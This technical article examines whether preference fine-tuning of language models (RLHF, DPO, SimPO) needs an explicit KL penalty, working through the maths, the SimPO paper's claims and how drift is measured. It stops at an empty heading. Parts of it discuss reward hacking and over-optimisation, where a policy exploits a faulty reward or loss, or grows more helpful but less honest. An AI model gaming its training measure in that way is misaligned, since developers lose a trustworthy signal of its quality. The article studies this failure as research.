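# Whether preference fine-tuning needs an explicit KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation

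## Preference fine-tuning, over-optimisation and the KL penalty

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers to a prompt is better. It usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a large corpus, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models in 2022 and AI companies have since used for GPT-4, Claude and other assistants.

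Preference judgements are an imperfect guide to quality, and a model can get worse if training pushes it too hard towards them. The usual safeguard is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still presents RLHF with this penalty, because a model that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit errors in that reward. Some newer methods drop the penalty. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) trained models without one and still measured a low divergence, which they attributed to a small learning rate, a broad preference dataset and the robustness of large models.

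### From demonstrations to preference pairs

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to make human-written answers to a set of prompts more probable. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). For a prompt $x$, the resulting model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$. Researchers call the model they train next the *policy*. They measure its drift from the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model, which is usually the SFT model.

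Each preference example consists of a prompt, a preferred ("winning") answer $y_w$ and a rejected ("losing") answer $y_l$. OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so a single ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs.

Most methods connect such pairs to a numerical score through the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and that the chance of people preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

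$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt does not change these probabilities. The model is a simplification because no set of scores can reproduce cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Human preferences are sometimes cyclic, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out.

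A *reward model* is a network that learns these scores from the pairs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), for example, the reward model predicts the log odds that labellers will prefer a given summary of a Reddit post. OpenAI trained InstructGPT reward models on four groups of labellers and found that they predicted the choices of a fifth group 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a good part of the error comes from disagreement among labellers.

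Developers can then train the policy in two settings. In *online training*, the policy generates answers, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of the answers that scored well. The cycle then repeats with new answers. Most of the early work uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as the algorithm. In *offline training*, the policy learns from a fixed set of answer pairs without generating any answers itself. Offline training is simpler and takes less compute, but it depends on *coverage*, the extent to which the data include the answers that the trained policy may produce. If the policy drifts towards answers that appear in none of the pairs, the data cannot correct it.

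### KL divergence in a three-answer example

The KL divergence from the reference model is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of the log ratio of policy probability to reference probability:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. After some training, the policy gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Answer A contributes 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.45), or about 0.173. Answer B contributes 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.45), or about −0.122, and C contributes nothing because its probability has not changed. The KL divergence is the sum of these contributions, about 0.05 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It is always positive unless the two distributions are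 identical, in which case it is zero.

The weights in this average come from the policy, which makes the measure lopsided. An answer that the policy has almost stopped giving adds almost nothing, while one that it gives half the time and the reference model gave once in a thousand adds about 3.1 nats.

Real prompts have too many possible answers to list, so training code estimates the divergence from samples. The policy generates an answer, and for each token (a word or part of a word), the code subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's. The sum of these differences is the log ratio for the whole answer.

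### The penalised objective and its optimum

RLHF combines the reward and the divergence in one objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of training prompts, and each nat of divergence lowers the objective by $\beta$ units of reward. The term $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ is the *explicit KL penalty*. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) is an early example of its use with language models, with the stated purpose of keeping the policy from moving too far from the original. For InstructGPT, OpenAI applied the penalty at each token to reduce over-optimisation of the reward model. Such implementations usually give the reward only once, at the end of the answer.

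The objective has an exact solution, and a short rearrangement shows it. For a given prompt, define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting the definition of $\pi^*$ into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The policy does not affect $Z(x)$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the policy equals $\pi^*$. The best policy under the penalty is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by $Z(x)$.

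In the three-answer example, suppose A has a reward of 1 and the other two have 0. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the answers probabilities of roughly 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06, at a divergence of 0.12 nats. With $\beta = 10$, the policy barely changes, and A's probability rises only to 0.47. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor for A is about 22,000, and its probability exceeds 99.99%.

As $\beta$ falls to zero, the policy comes to give only its highest-scoring answer, which Raheja and Pochhi's survey describes as preference collapse. Besides restraining a policy that might exploit a faulty reward, the penalty changes the solution to the optimisation problem from one best reply to a distribution over replies. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis, develops this view by treating the optimum as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and the reward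 as the evidence that updates it.

### The DPO and SimPO losses

The formula for the optimum also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

so a policy and a reference model together determine a set of rewards for which that policy would be optimal. With $\beta = 1$, the policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 is the best one for rewards of about 0.29, −0.41 and 0, give or take a constant.

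*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) turned this observation into a training method, DPO, which needs no separate reward model. The derivation puts the expression for the reward into the Bradley–Terry model. Since $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, it cancels in the difference. What remains is the probability of the observed preference written in terms of the policy alone, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the dataset of pairs:

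$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the score DPO gives an answer, and $\theta$ are the weights that training adjusts. Training lowers the loss by raising the winning answer's probability above the losing answer's, with each measured relative to its probability under the reference model.

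SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) keeps the same outer shape and replaces the score inside it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\bar s_\theta(x,y_w) - \bar s_\theta(x,y_l) - \gamma\big)\Big], \qquad \bar s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

An answer's score $\bar s_\theta$ is now $\beta$ times its average log-probability per token, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The constant $\gamma$ is the *target margin*, the amount by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the rejected one's. Because SimPO has no reference model, $\beta$ only scales the difference between scores, whereas in DPO it sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, as in the penalised objective. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5, with a target margin between 0.5 and 1.5.

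Suppose labellers preferred C to A, both answers are one token long, and $\beta = 1$. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so the two answers have equal DPO scores, and C scores higher as soon as its probability rises relative to A's. Under SimPO, C starts 1.5 below A because the policy gives C a probability of 0.10 and A a probability of 0.45, and C scores higher only once the policy makes it the more probable answer. Meng and colleagues designed SimPO this way because a model generates text from its own probabilities, without using a reference model. When they checked a DPO-trained model on its training data, the preferred answer had the lower average log-probability in almost half of the pairs that DPO's score ranked correctly.

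### Where the reference model enters

Authors use "KL regularisation" loosely, so the term can cover methods that have different effects. An explicit penalty is a term in the training objective, computed on answers that the current policy has just produced. It therefore acts on the policy's behaviour at every step, including behaviour absent from the preference data.

DPO's loss includes a reference model but no penalty term. The code computes the log ratios only on the stored winning and losing answers and never estimates the KL divergence. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as "implicitly integrated" through the reference model. This accurately describes the derivation, but Raheja and Pochhi note that the constraint applies only at the optimum, so it restricts the policy less during training than the phrase suggests.

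Researchers can also measure the divergence without using it in training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the penalty to zero in most of their reinforcement learning runs and used the KL divergence to measure how far optimisation had gone. Meng and colleagues also reported a divergence for SimPO that was not part of its loss, but they measured it on the winning answers in a held-out set rather than on answers sampled from the policy. The choice of answers can change the average considerably. In the three-answer example, the KL divergence is 0.05, but the log ratio is 0.29 on A alone and −0.41 on B alone.

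If a policy stays near its starting point without an explicit penalty, something else must be keeping it there. Such influences are called *implicit regularisation*, and the clearest examples are taking few training steps and keeping each step small.

### Over-optimisation, forgetting and degeneration

*Over-optimisation* occurs when the measure used in training keeps improving while true quality stalls or falls. For example, if a reward model slightly favours long answers, a policy may learn to pad its replies, which raises its reward but leaves readers less satisfied. In offline training, where there may be no reward model, the measure is the loss or the share of preference pairs that the policy ranks correctly.

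Observing over-optimisation requires a second, more trustworthy measure, and human judgements are expensive to collect in bulk. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy models on those labels and optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later declined, while the proxy score kept rising.

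*Forgetting* is the loss of skills that the starting model had. For example, a model fine-tuned on polite conversation for long enough may become worse at arithmetic. This can happen even when the reward model scores conversation accurately, because the training prompts may contain no arithmetic. Forgetting shows up in tests of the older skills, but not in a comparison of proxy and gold scores on the training task.

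*Degeneration* is collapse into repetitive or incoherent text, such as a summary that only repeats one phrase. Meng and colleagues saw long, repetitive output when they removed the division by length from SimPO's loss. Degeneration can accompany over-optimisation if the faulty measure rewards repetition, but a fluent answer can be just as over-optimised. Degeneration also differs from the loss of variety under a very small $\beta$, where the one remaining answer may be readable.

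A remedy for one of these failures may not help with another, as the InstructGPT experiments showed early on. OpenAI had included the KL penalty to limit over-optimisation, but the models still did worse on several public language benchmarks, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* calls an "alignment tax". Raising the penalty coefficient significantly reduced the reward and never fully restored performance on DROP and SQuAD, the two reading-comprehension benchmarks used for the test. Mixing some pretraining text into the updates reversed the declines on both, with little reduction in reward.

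## The claim that three factors can replace the penalty

SimPO drew attention because it beat DPO at chat without a reference model. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with its own, Meng and colleagues reported length-adjusted win rates 3.8 to 6.4 percentage points above DPO's in their four main setups. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 more technical problems, SimPO's lead ranged from 1.2 to 7.5 points. Meng and colleagues also offer an explanation of why the policy did not degrade without a KL penalty.

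### The wording of the claim

Meng and colleagues give their explanation in one paragraph, headed "Preventing catastrophic forgetting without KL regularization". They list three practical factors: a small learning rate, a preference dataset that covers diverse domains and tasks, and the "intrinsic robustness of LLMs to learn from new data without forgetting prior knowledge". They write that together these factors let the model learn from the preference data while keeping its ability to generalise, and that the KL divergence from the reference model is low in practice. The paper first appeared in May 2024, and they list more discussion of KL regularisation among the changes in its third version, from that November.

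Meng and colleagues refer to forgetting in the heading and in their description of the robustness factor. They address over-optimisation only later, next to the divergence measurements, where they call SimPO's divergence "reasonably small". They saw no collapse or degeneration in properly tuned runs, but they caution that without explicit regularisation towards the reference model, SimPO could in principle still lead to reward hacking. By this they mean that the model reaches a low loss while its answers get worse, which is over-optimisation with the loss as the faulty measure.

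The paper therefore makes a fairly confident claim about forgetting and drift but a much more guarded one about over-optimisation. Readers who cite the three factors as a reason to drop the penalty altogether go beyond what it claims.

### The argument in four steps

With those steps included, the argument runs as follows:

1. Each of the three factors limits how far the policy drifts from the reference model.
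2. Together, the factors keep the KL divergence low.
3. A low KL divergence prevents over-optimisation.
4. An explicit KL penalty therefore adds nothing that training needs.

Meng and colleagues assert that the factors keep the divergence low, but not that a low divergence rules out over-optimisation. These two claims need different kinds of evidence. The paper's caveat about reward hacking is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion that a penalty adds nothing.

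Showing that each factor limits drift would need controlled comparisons, in which researchers change one factor, hold the others fixed and measure the divergence each time. Meng and colleagues tried several learning rates on the same model, but reported benchmark scores rather than divergences. All their setups took their prompts from one dataset, UltraFeedback, so the breadth of the data varied little. A test of breadth would need a narrow dataset of the same size and quality for comparison.

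Robustness is the hardest of the factors to test, because its description comes close to restating the result. A model is robust in the paper's sense if it learns new things without forgetting old ones, so robustness cannot also explain why the model did not forget. To avoid this circularity, researchers would have to pick a property they can measure before fine-tuning, such as the number of parameters or the amount of pretraining data, and show that it predicts how far a model drifts.

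Showing that the three factors together keep the divergence low requires a measurement of the divergence on the policy's own answers and a standard for what counts as low. The obvious standard is a policy trained with an explicit penalty of ordinary strength. Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO, which has no penalty term either, and left a comparison with PPO to future work. Their measurements can show whether SimPO drifts more or less than DPO, but not whether it stays as close to the reference model as a penalised policy would.

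The list of factors may also be incomplete. A small learning rate limits drift only if the number of steps is also limited, since many small steps can move a policy as far as a few large ones. All the preference runs went through the data once, in batches of 128 pairs. Meng and colleagues chose these settings after preliminary tests with up to three passes, because they generally worked best. A developer who kept the three factors but trained for ten passes could not count on the same result.

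Divergence measurements alone cannot establish that a low divergence prevents over-optimisation. Researchers would have to check the measure used in training against a more trustworthy one at many divergences, as Gao and colleagues did. The claim fails if true quality is already falling while the divergence is still low. The trustworthy measure also has to cover the qualities that might suffer. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments concentrated on helpfulness and neglected safety, honesty and fairness, so a policy that became more helpful and less honest could have passed most of their tests.

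The most direct way to test whether a penalty is needed is to train with and without one on the same data, with equal effort spent on tuning both versions. Some runs should lack the other safeguards, for example because the learning rate is too high or the data too narrow. A penalty that makes no difference in a well-tuned run may still help when those safeguards are missing.

Tuning can partly replace the penalty. The SimPO search covered two values of $\beta$, six target margins and four learning rates, or 48 possible combinations. A developer who picks the best of these by testing the quality of the answers will discard runs in which the loss fell but quality did not improve. The proper tuning mentioned in the caveat therefore requires a measure of quality good enough to tune against. Without one, a run that exploits the preference data may look like the best.

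### The divergence experiment

Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraChat-200k, a set of example conversations, to produce the reference model. They then trained policies on UltraFeedback with DPO and with SimPO at different values of $\beta$. During training, they measured the divergence from the reference model on the preferred answers in a held-out set, and they compared the finished policies on AlpacaEval 2.

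Raising $\beta$ reduced the divergence for both methods, and at high values it reduced DPO's more sharply. But a smaller $\beta$ could give a better win rate on AlpacaEval 2, despite the higher divergence. Meng and colleagues suggest that keeping the policy close to a weak reference model may have little benefit. The reference model here was weak, with a length-adjusted win rate of 8.4%, which SimPO raised to 21.5% in the main results. They also note that a large $\beta$ worked better for Llama-3-Instruct, which had a win rate of 26.0% before preference training. In later experiments with that model, they used a $\beta$ of 10, compared with 2.0 for Mistral-7B.

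This experiment varied $\beta$, which is not one of the three factors. The learning rate, the breadth of the data and the robustness of the model might all have helped to limit the divergence, but varying $\beta$ does not measure how much any of them contributed. The experiment does show that the loss itself affects the divergence, even in a method without a reference model.

The gradient of SimPO's loss explains how. Let $\Delta$ be the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The strength with which a pair pushes the policy is proportional to

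$$\beta\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta\Delta)$$

where $\gamma$ is the target margin. The push weakens as $\Delta$ grows, and it weakens sooner when $\beta$ is large. Take the margin of 1.6 that Meng and colleagues used for Mistral-7B. With $\beta = 2$, a pair whose gap $\Delta$ has reached 0.8 still pushes with 60% of the strength it had at a gap of zero. With $\beta = 10$ and the same margin, it pushes with about 0.2% of that strength. Training with the larger $\beta$ therefore loses interest in a pair after a much smaller change in the policy.

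DPO behaves similarly, except that its scores depend on log ratios to the reference model. For the preferred answer to lead by 1 in DPO's score, its log ratio must exceed the rejected answer's by 100 nats when $\beta = 0.01$, but by only 10 nats when $\beta = 0.1$. Meng and colleagues searched this range of $\beta$ for DPO.

The difference between the two losses may also explain why DPO's divergence fell more sharply. DPO gives both answers the same starting score, so as $\beta$ grows, a smaller change is enough to separate them. SimPO gives some preferred answers a lower starting score, and no choice of $\beta$ removes that deficit. In the three-answer example, where the preferred answer C began at 0.10 and A at 0.45, any policy that makes C at least as probable as A has a KL divergence of at least 0.13 nats. DPO can score C above A with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

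Within the range tested on Mistral-7B, policies that drifted further from the reference model could achieve higher win rates, which counts against the view that staying close to that model protects quality. This does not refute the premise that low divergence prevents over-optimisation, since the policies with higher divergence may not have reached the point at which quality declines. But evidence for the premise would have to include policies that drifted far and got worse, and the reported trend was the opposite. The win rates also come from a single judge, GPT-4 Turbo. Adjusting for length removes one known bias of that judge, but a policy could still gain by appealing to its other biases.

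### Held-out answers and the policy's own answers

Meng and colleagues measured the divergence on held-out preferred answers instead of the policy's own, and they do not state the formula, the estimator or the unit. The simplest possibility is that they averaged the log ratio over those answers. Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the distribution from which the preferred answers come. For a given prompt, the average is then

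$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

The equality follows from adding and subtracting $\log q(y \mid x)$ inside the average. The right-hand side is the distance from the preferred answers to the reference model minus the distance from the preferred answers to the policy. It measures how much better the policy predicts the held-out answers than the reference model does. If the two predict them equally well, the result is zero, however much the policy and the reference model differ. If $q$ equals the policy, the last term is zero and the formula gives the true KL divergence.

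Suppose the held-out preferred answer in the three-answer example is always C. Training shifts nearly all of B's probability to A, so the policy gives A a probability of 0.89, B 0.01 and C 0.10. C's probability has not changed, so its log ratio is zero, and so is the held-out measurement. The true divergence is about 0.57 nats, more than ten times the 0.05 nats of the milder policy in the previous section.

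Unlike a true KL divergence, the held-out average can be negative. This happens when training makes the preferred answers less probable than they were at the start, as long as the rejected answers lose even more. Such declines are plausible here, since Meng and colleagues found that larger target margins tended to reduce the likelihood of preferred answers. The average can also be small for a policy that has changed a good deal, because gains in probability on some held-out answers can cancel losses on others.

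Another way to use the held-out answers avoids negative values. At each position in an answer, the code compares the two models' full distributions over the next token and computes the KL divergence between them. The true divergence for a whole answer is the sum of these terms along text that the policy writes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

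Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$. If the answers come from the held-out set instead, every term is still zero or positive, but the comparison covers only contexts that appear in the held-out answers.

Suppose the reference model begins 5% of its answers with the word "Great" and the policy has learned to begin 20% that way. After "Great", the policy continues with effusive praise that the reference model would hardly ever write, and the two models diverge by 50 nats over the rest of the answer. After any other opening, they behave identically. If no held-out answer begins with "Great", the position-by-position measurement includes only the divergence at the opening word, about 0.14 nats. The true divergence is 0.14 plus 20% of 50, or about 10.1 nats.

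This kind of blind spot matters for over-optimisation in particular, because a policy that exploits a faulty measure often does so with answers that are rare in the data, where the measure has had little correction. Held-out preferred answers are ones that labellers or an automatic judge liked, so they may include few examples of the exploit. Low divergence on them is better evidence against forgetting than against over-optimisation, since it mainly shows that the policy gives ordinary good answers about the same probability as before.

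How much the held-out figure differs from the true one depends on how closely the held-out answers resemble the policy's own. In the divergence experiment, the answers came from the existing UltraFeedback dataset. For their instruction-tuned models, Meng and colleagues instead generated new answers with the starting model, to reduce the mismatch between that model and the preference data. They sampled five answers to each prompt and used a separate reward model to pick the best and the worst. A held-out measurement on those pairs would probably have been closer to the true divergence, at least early in training, before the policy had moved far from the starting model.

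The missing unit makes "reasonably small" even harder to interpret. A divergence of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 40 nats over a 400-token answer, so readers can't compare SimPO's drift with a penalised policy's without knowing whether the figure is an average per token or a total per answer.

The code for the SimPO loss does not show which calculation produced the figure. In the implementation documented by PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library, the loss function takes only the policy's average log-probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers. It does not use the reference model, so a developer who wants to know the KL divergence has to load that model and compute the divergence separately. Doing so at every step would cancel part of SimPO's savings, which Meng and colleagues put at roughly 20% of run time and 10% of memory per GPU compared with a standard implementation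 of DPO. A developer could instead sample answers from the policy at a handful of checkpoints and score them with both models to estimate the divergence directly, using a small fraction of the computation.

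## Low learning rates

The learning rate controls how far each training step changes a model's weights. It is the first of the three factors in the SimPO paper, and Meng and colleagues trained their four main models at peak rates between $3 \times 10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$. In the two setups where they also did the supervised fine-tuning, they used a rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for that stage, 33 to 67 times the rates they used for preference training in those setups.

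Such low rates are common in preference fine-tuning. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists rates from $10^{-7}$ to $3 \times 10^{-7}$ for both DPO and SimPO, across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) used $10^{-6}$ for online runs with an explicit KL penalty. When developers combine a penalty with a low rate, they cannot tell from a successful run which of the two kept the policy close to its starting point.

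### How far each weight can move

Meng and colleagues trained all their models with Adam, the standard optimiser for language models. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $\hat m$ of the gradient and a running average $\hat v$ of the squared gradient. At every step it changes the weight by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient has the same sign and size at every step, the fraction is 1 or −1 and the weight moves by exactly $\eta$. If the sign keeps changing, $\hat m$ averages out towards zero and the weight moves much less.

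The size of the gradient cancels in Adam's update, because doubling every gradient doubles both the numerator and the denominator. DPO and SimPO gradients can differ greatly in size, since only SimPO divides by length, but under Adam the same learning rate gives both methods about the same maximum change in the weights.

The sum of the learning rates over all steps gives a rough limit on how far any weight can move. UltraFeedback has about 60,000 preference pairs, so one pass in batches of 128 takes about 470 steps. Meng and colleagues raised the rate from zero to its peak over the first 10% of the steps and then lowered it along a cosine curve. The average rate in each phase is half the peak, so the rates add up to about 235 times the peak. At a peak of $10^{-6}$, a weight can therefore move by about $2.35 \times 10^{-4}$, which is just over 1% of a weight of 0.02.

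The same calculation for supervised fine-tuning on 200,000 conversations gives about 1,560 steps and a limit of 0.016 on the change in each weight. This limit is 66 times the one for the SimPO stage.

Most weights will stay well inside the limit. A weight whose gradient changes sign at random follows a random walk, and with this schedule it typically ends about 13 steps at the peak learning rate from where it began. The limit is not strict, though, because with Adam's usual settings a weight whose gradient suddenly grows can move by up to about three times the learning rate in one step.

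Smaller batches raise the limit because they give more steps per pass over the data. Meng and colleagues also tried batches of 32 pairs, which would quadruple both the steps per pass and the limit at the same learning rate.

### From weight changes to KL divergence

A limit on each weight does not directly limit the change in the model's answers, because billions of tiny changes can add up. The link between the two is the Fisher information. Let $\delta$ be the list of all the weight changes. For small changes,

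$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta+\delta} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\top\big]$$

Here $\theta$ are the starting weights and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. The formula has no term proportional to $\delta$ because the divergence is never negative and is zero when $\delta = 0$, so it has a minimum there and its slope is zero. To a first approximation, $\delta^\top F\,\delta$ is the average squared change in an answer's log-probability. Weight changes that leave every answer's probability unchanged add nothing to the divergence, however large they are.

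The KL divergence scales with the square of the weight changes. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 2.5, from $4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$, should therefore increase the divergence about sixfold ($2.5^2 = 6.25$), if the weights move in the same direction.

The three-answer example shows the effect. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number, or logit, for each answer, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. Labellers preferred C to A. SimPO's gradient then raises C's logit and lowers A's by the same amount, and it leaves B's alone. Call the distance that each of the two has moved $s$. With a steady gradient, Adam makes $s$ equal to the sum of the learning rates so far. For $\beta = 2$ and a target margin of 1.6, training follows this path:

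| Logit shift $s$ | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | SimPO loss | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 4.62 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 3.06 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.04 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.033 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.0006 | 1.49 |

The Fisher formula gives a divergence of about $0.21s^2$ here for a shift of $s$. Increasing the shift from 0.4 to 1 multiplies the true divergence by 6.5, close to the predicted 6.25. The formula is no longer accurate at a shift of 3, where it gives 1.92 nats and the true divergence is 1.49 nats.

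Real training may depart from the prediction in other ways. A higher rate can change the direction of later steps, because each gradient depends on the weights that earlier steps produced. The gradient also weakens once the policy has separated most of the pairs. Adam would cancel a uniform weakening, but with its usual settings $\hat v$ averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps, longer than the whole run. The large early gradients therefore keep the denominator of Adam's update high, and the weak later gradients produce smaller steps. A run at a higher rate reaches this stage sooner, so its divergence may grow by less than a factor of six.

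The formula also describes an average over prompts. This average can be low even when the changes on a few prompts are large, and a low learning rate does not spread the changes more evenly.

### Where training stops

In the table above, the loss falls at every step and never reaches a minimum, because SimPO's loss for a single pair always decreases as the gap between the two answers' average log-probabilities grows. An average log-probability cannot exceed zero, so the gap can grow without limit only if the rejected answer's probability goes to zero. In the example, endless training would give C a probability of 1, at a divergence of 2.30 nats. A low learning rate does not change this end point, and the policy stays close to the reference model only because training stops before reaching it.

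An explicit KL penalty changes which policy is optimal. Suppose a reward model gives C a reward of 1 and the other answers 0, and the KL penalty has a coefficient of 1. The optimal policy then has a divergence of 0.07 nats from the reference model. Once training reaches that policy, further steps don't change it. The learning rate doesn't change the optimum, only how quickly and smoothly training reaches it.

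A low rate is therefore closer to early stopping, in which developers end training before the loss has reached its minimum. For simple losses, early stopping is nearly equivalent to a penalty on the distance from the starting weights. Let $w$ be how far the model has moved in one direction, and let the loss be $\frac{1}{2}h(w - w^*)^2$, with its minimum at $w^*$. After $t$ steps of plain gradient descent at rate $\eta$,

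$$w = \big[1 - (1 - \eta h)^t\big]\,w^* \approx \eta t h\,w^*$$

as long as $\eta t h$ is small. If developers instead add a penalty $\frac{1}{2}\alpha w^2$ and train until the loss stops falling, they get $w = \frac{h}{h + \alpha}\,w^*$, or about $\frac{h}{\alpha}\,w^*$ for a strong penalty. The two results agree when $\alpha = 1/(\eta t)$. Halving the learning rate or the number of steps then has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

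This equivalence helps explain why a low learning rate can partly replace a penalty, and Gao and colleagues likewise compared the effect of the KL penalty in their online runs to early stopping. The equivalence holds only roughly for SimPO, which has a different loss and uses Adam. The equivalent penalty also acts on distances between weights, whereas a KL penalty acts on changes in the answers.

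Developers who use early stopping normally test the model on held-out data and stop when the result gets worse. A fixed schedule with a low learning rate has no such test, so developers rely on tuning, and the outcome depends on the measure they tune against. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with DPO at many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. When they picked the combination with the lowest validation loss, its chat score was on average 62% of the way from the best score to the worst, and for the smallest model it was the worst score.

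The shape of the loss also affects where training stops. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, models the end of training with a tolerance $\tau$, which stands for the combined effect of noise, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. A pair stops influencing the policy once its gradient falls below $\tau$. The same reasoning applied to SimPO gives a final gap in average log-probability of

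$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\gamma + \ln\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)\right]$$

With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1.6$, a tolerance of 0.1 gives a gap of 2.3, and a tolerance of 0.01 gives a gap of 3.4. Making the tolerance ten times stricter widens the gap by only about half. According to this model, the flattening of the loss partly explains a low divergence. Kruzhilov estimated $\tau$ from the same experiments that the model describes, mostly with plain gradient descent, so the model is more useful for describing those experiments than for predicting the drift of a new SimPO run.

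### What additional epochs do

Training for three epochs, or full passes through the data, would take about 1,410 steps. If the learning-rate schedule is stretched to match, the limit on each weight's movement at a peak rate of $10^{-6}$ rises to about $7 \times 10^{-4}$. The divergence could then be up to nine times as high as after one epoch. Ten epochs at $4 \times 10^{-7}$ would allow four times as much movement as one epoch at $10^{-6}$, despite the lower rate.

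Developers could offset the extra movement from additional epochs by dividing the learning rate by the number of epochs, but the resulting policy might still differ. SimPO's gradient gives the most weight to pairs in which the policy still assigns a higher probability to the rejected answer. After the first epoch, these pairs are likely to include many that the labellers or the automatic judge got wrong. More of the policy's movement may therefore come from memorising mistakes in later epochs, even if the total movement is the same. This would fit Meng and colleagues' finding that one epoch generally worked best, although they did not test this explanation.

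### SimPO at three learning rates

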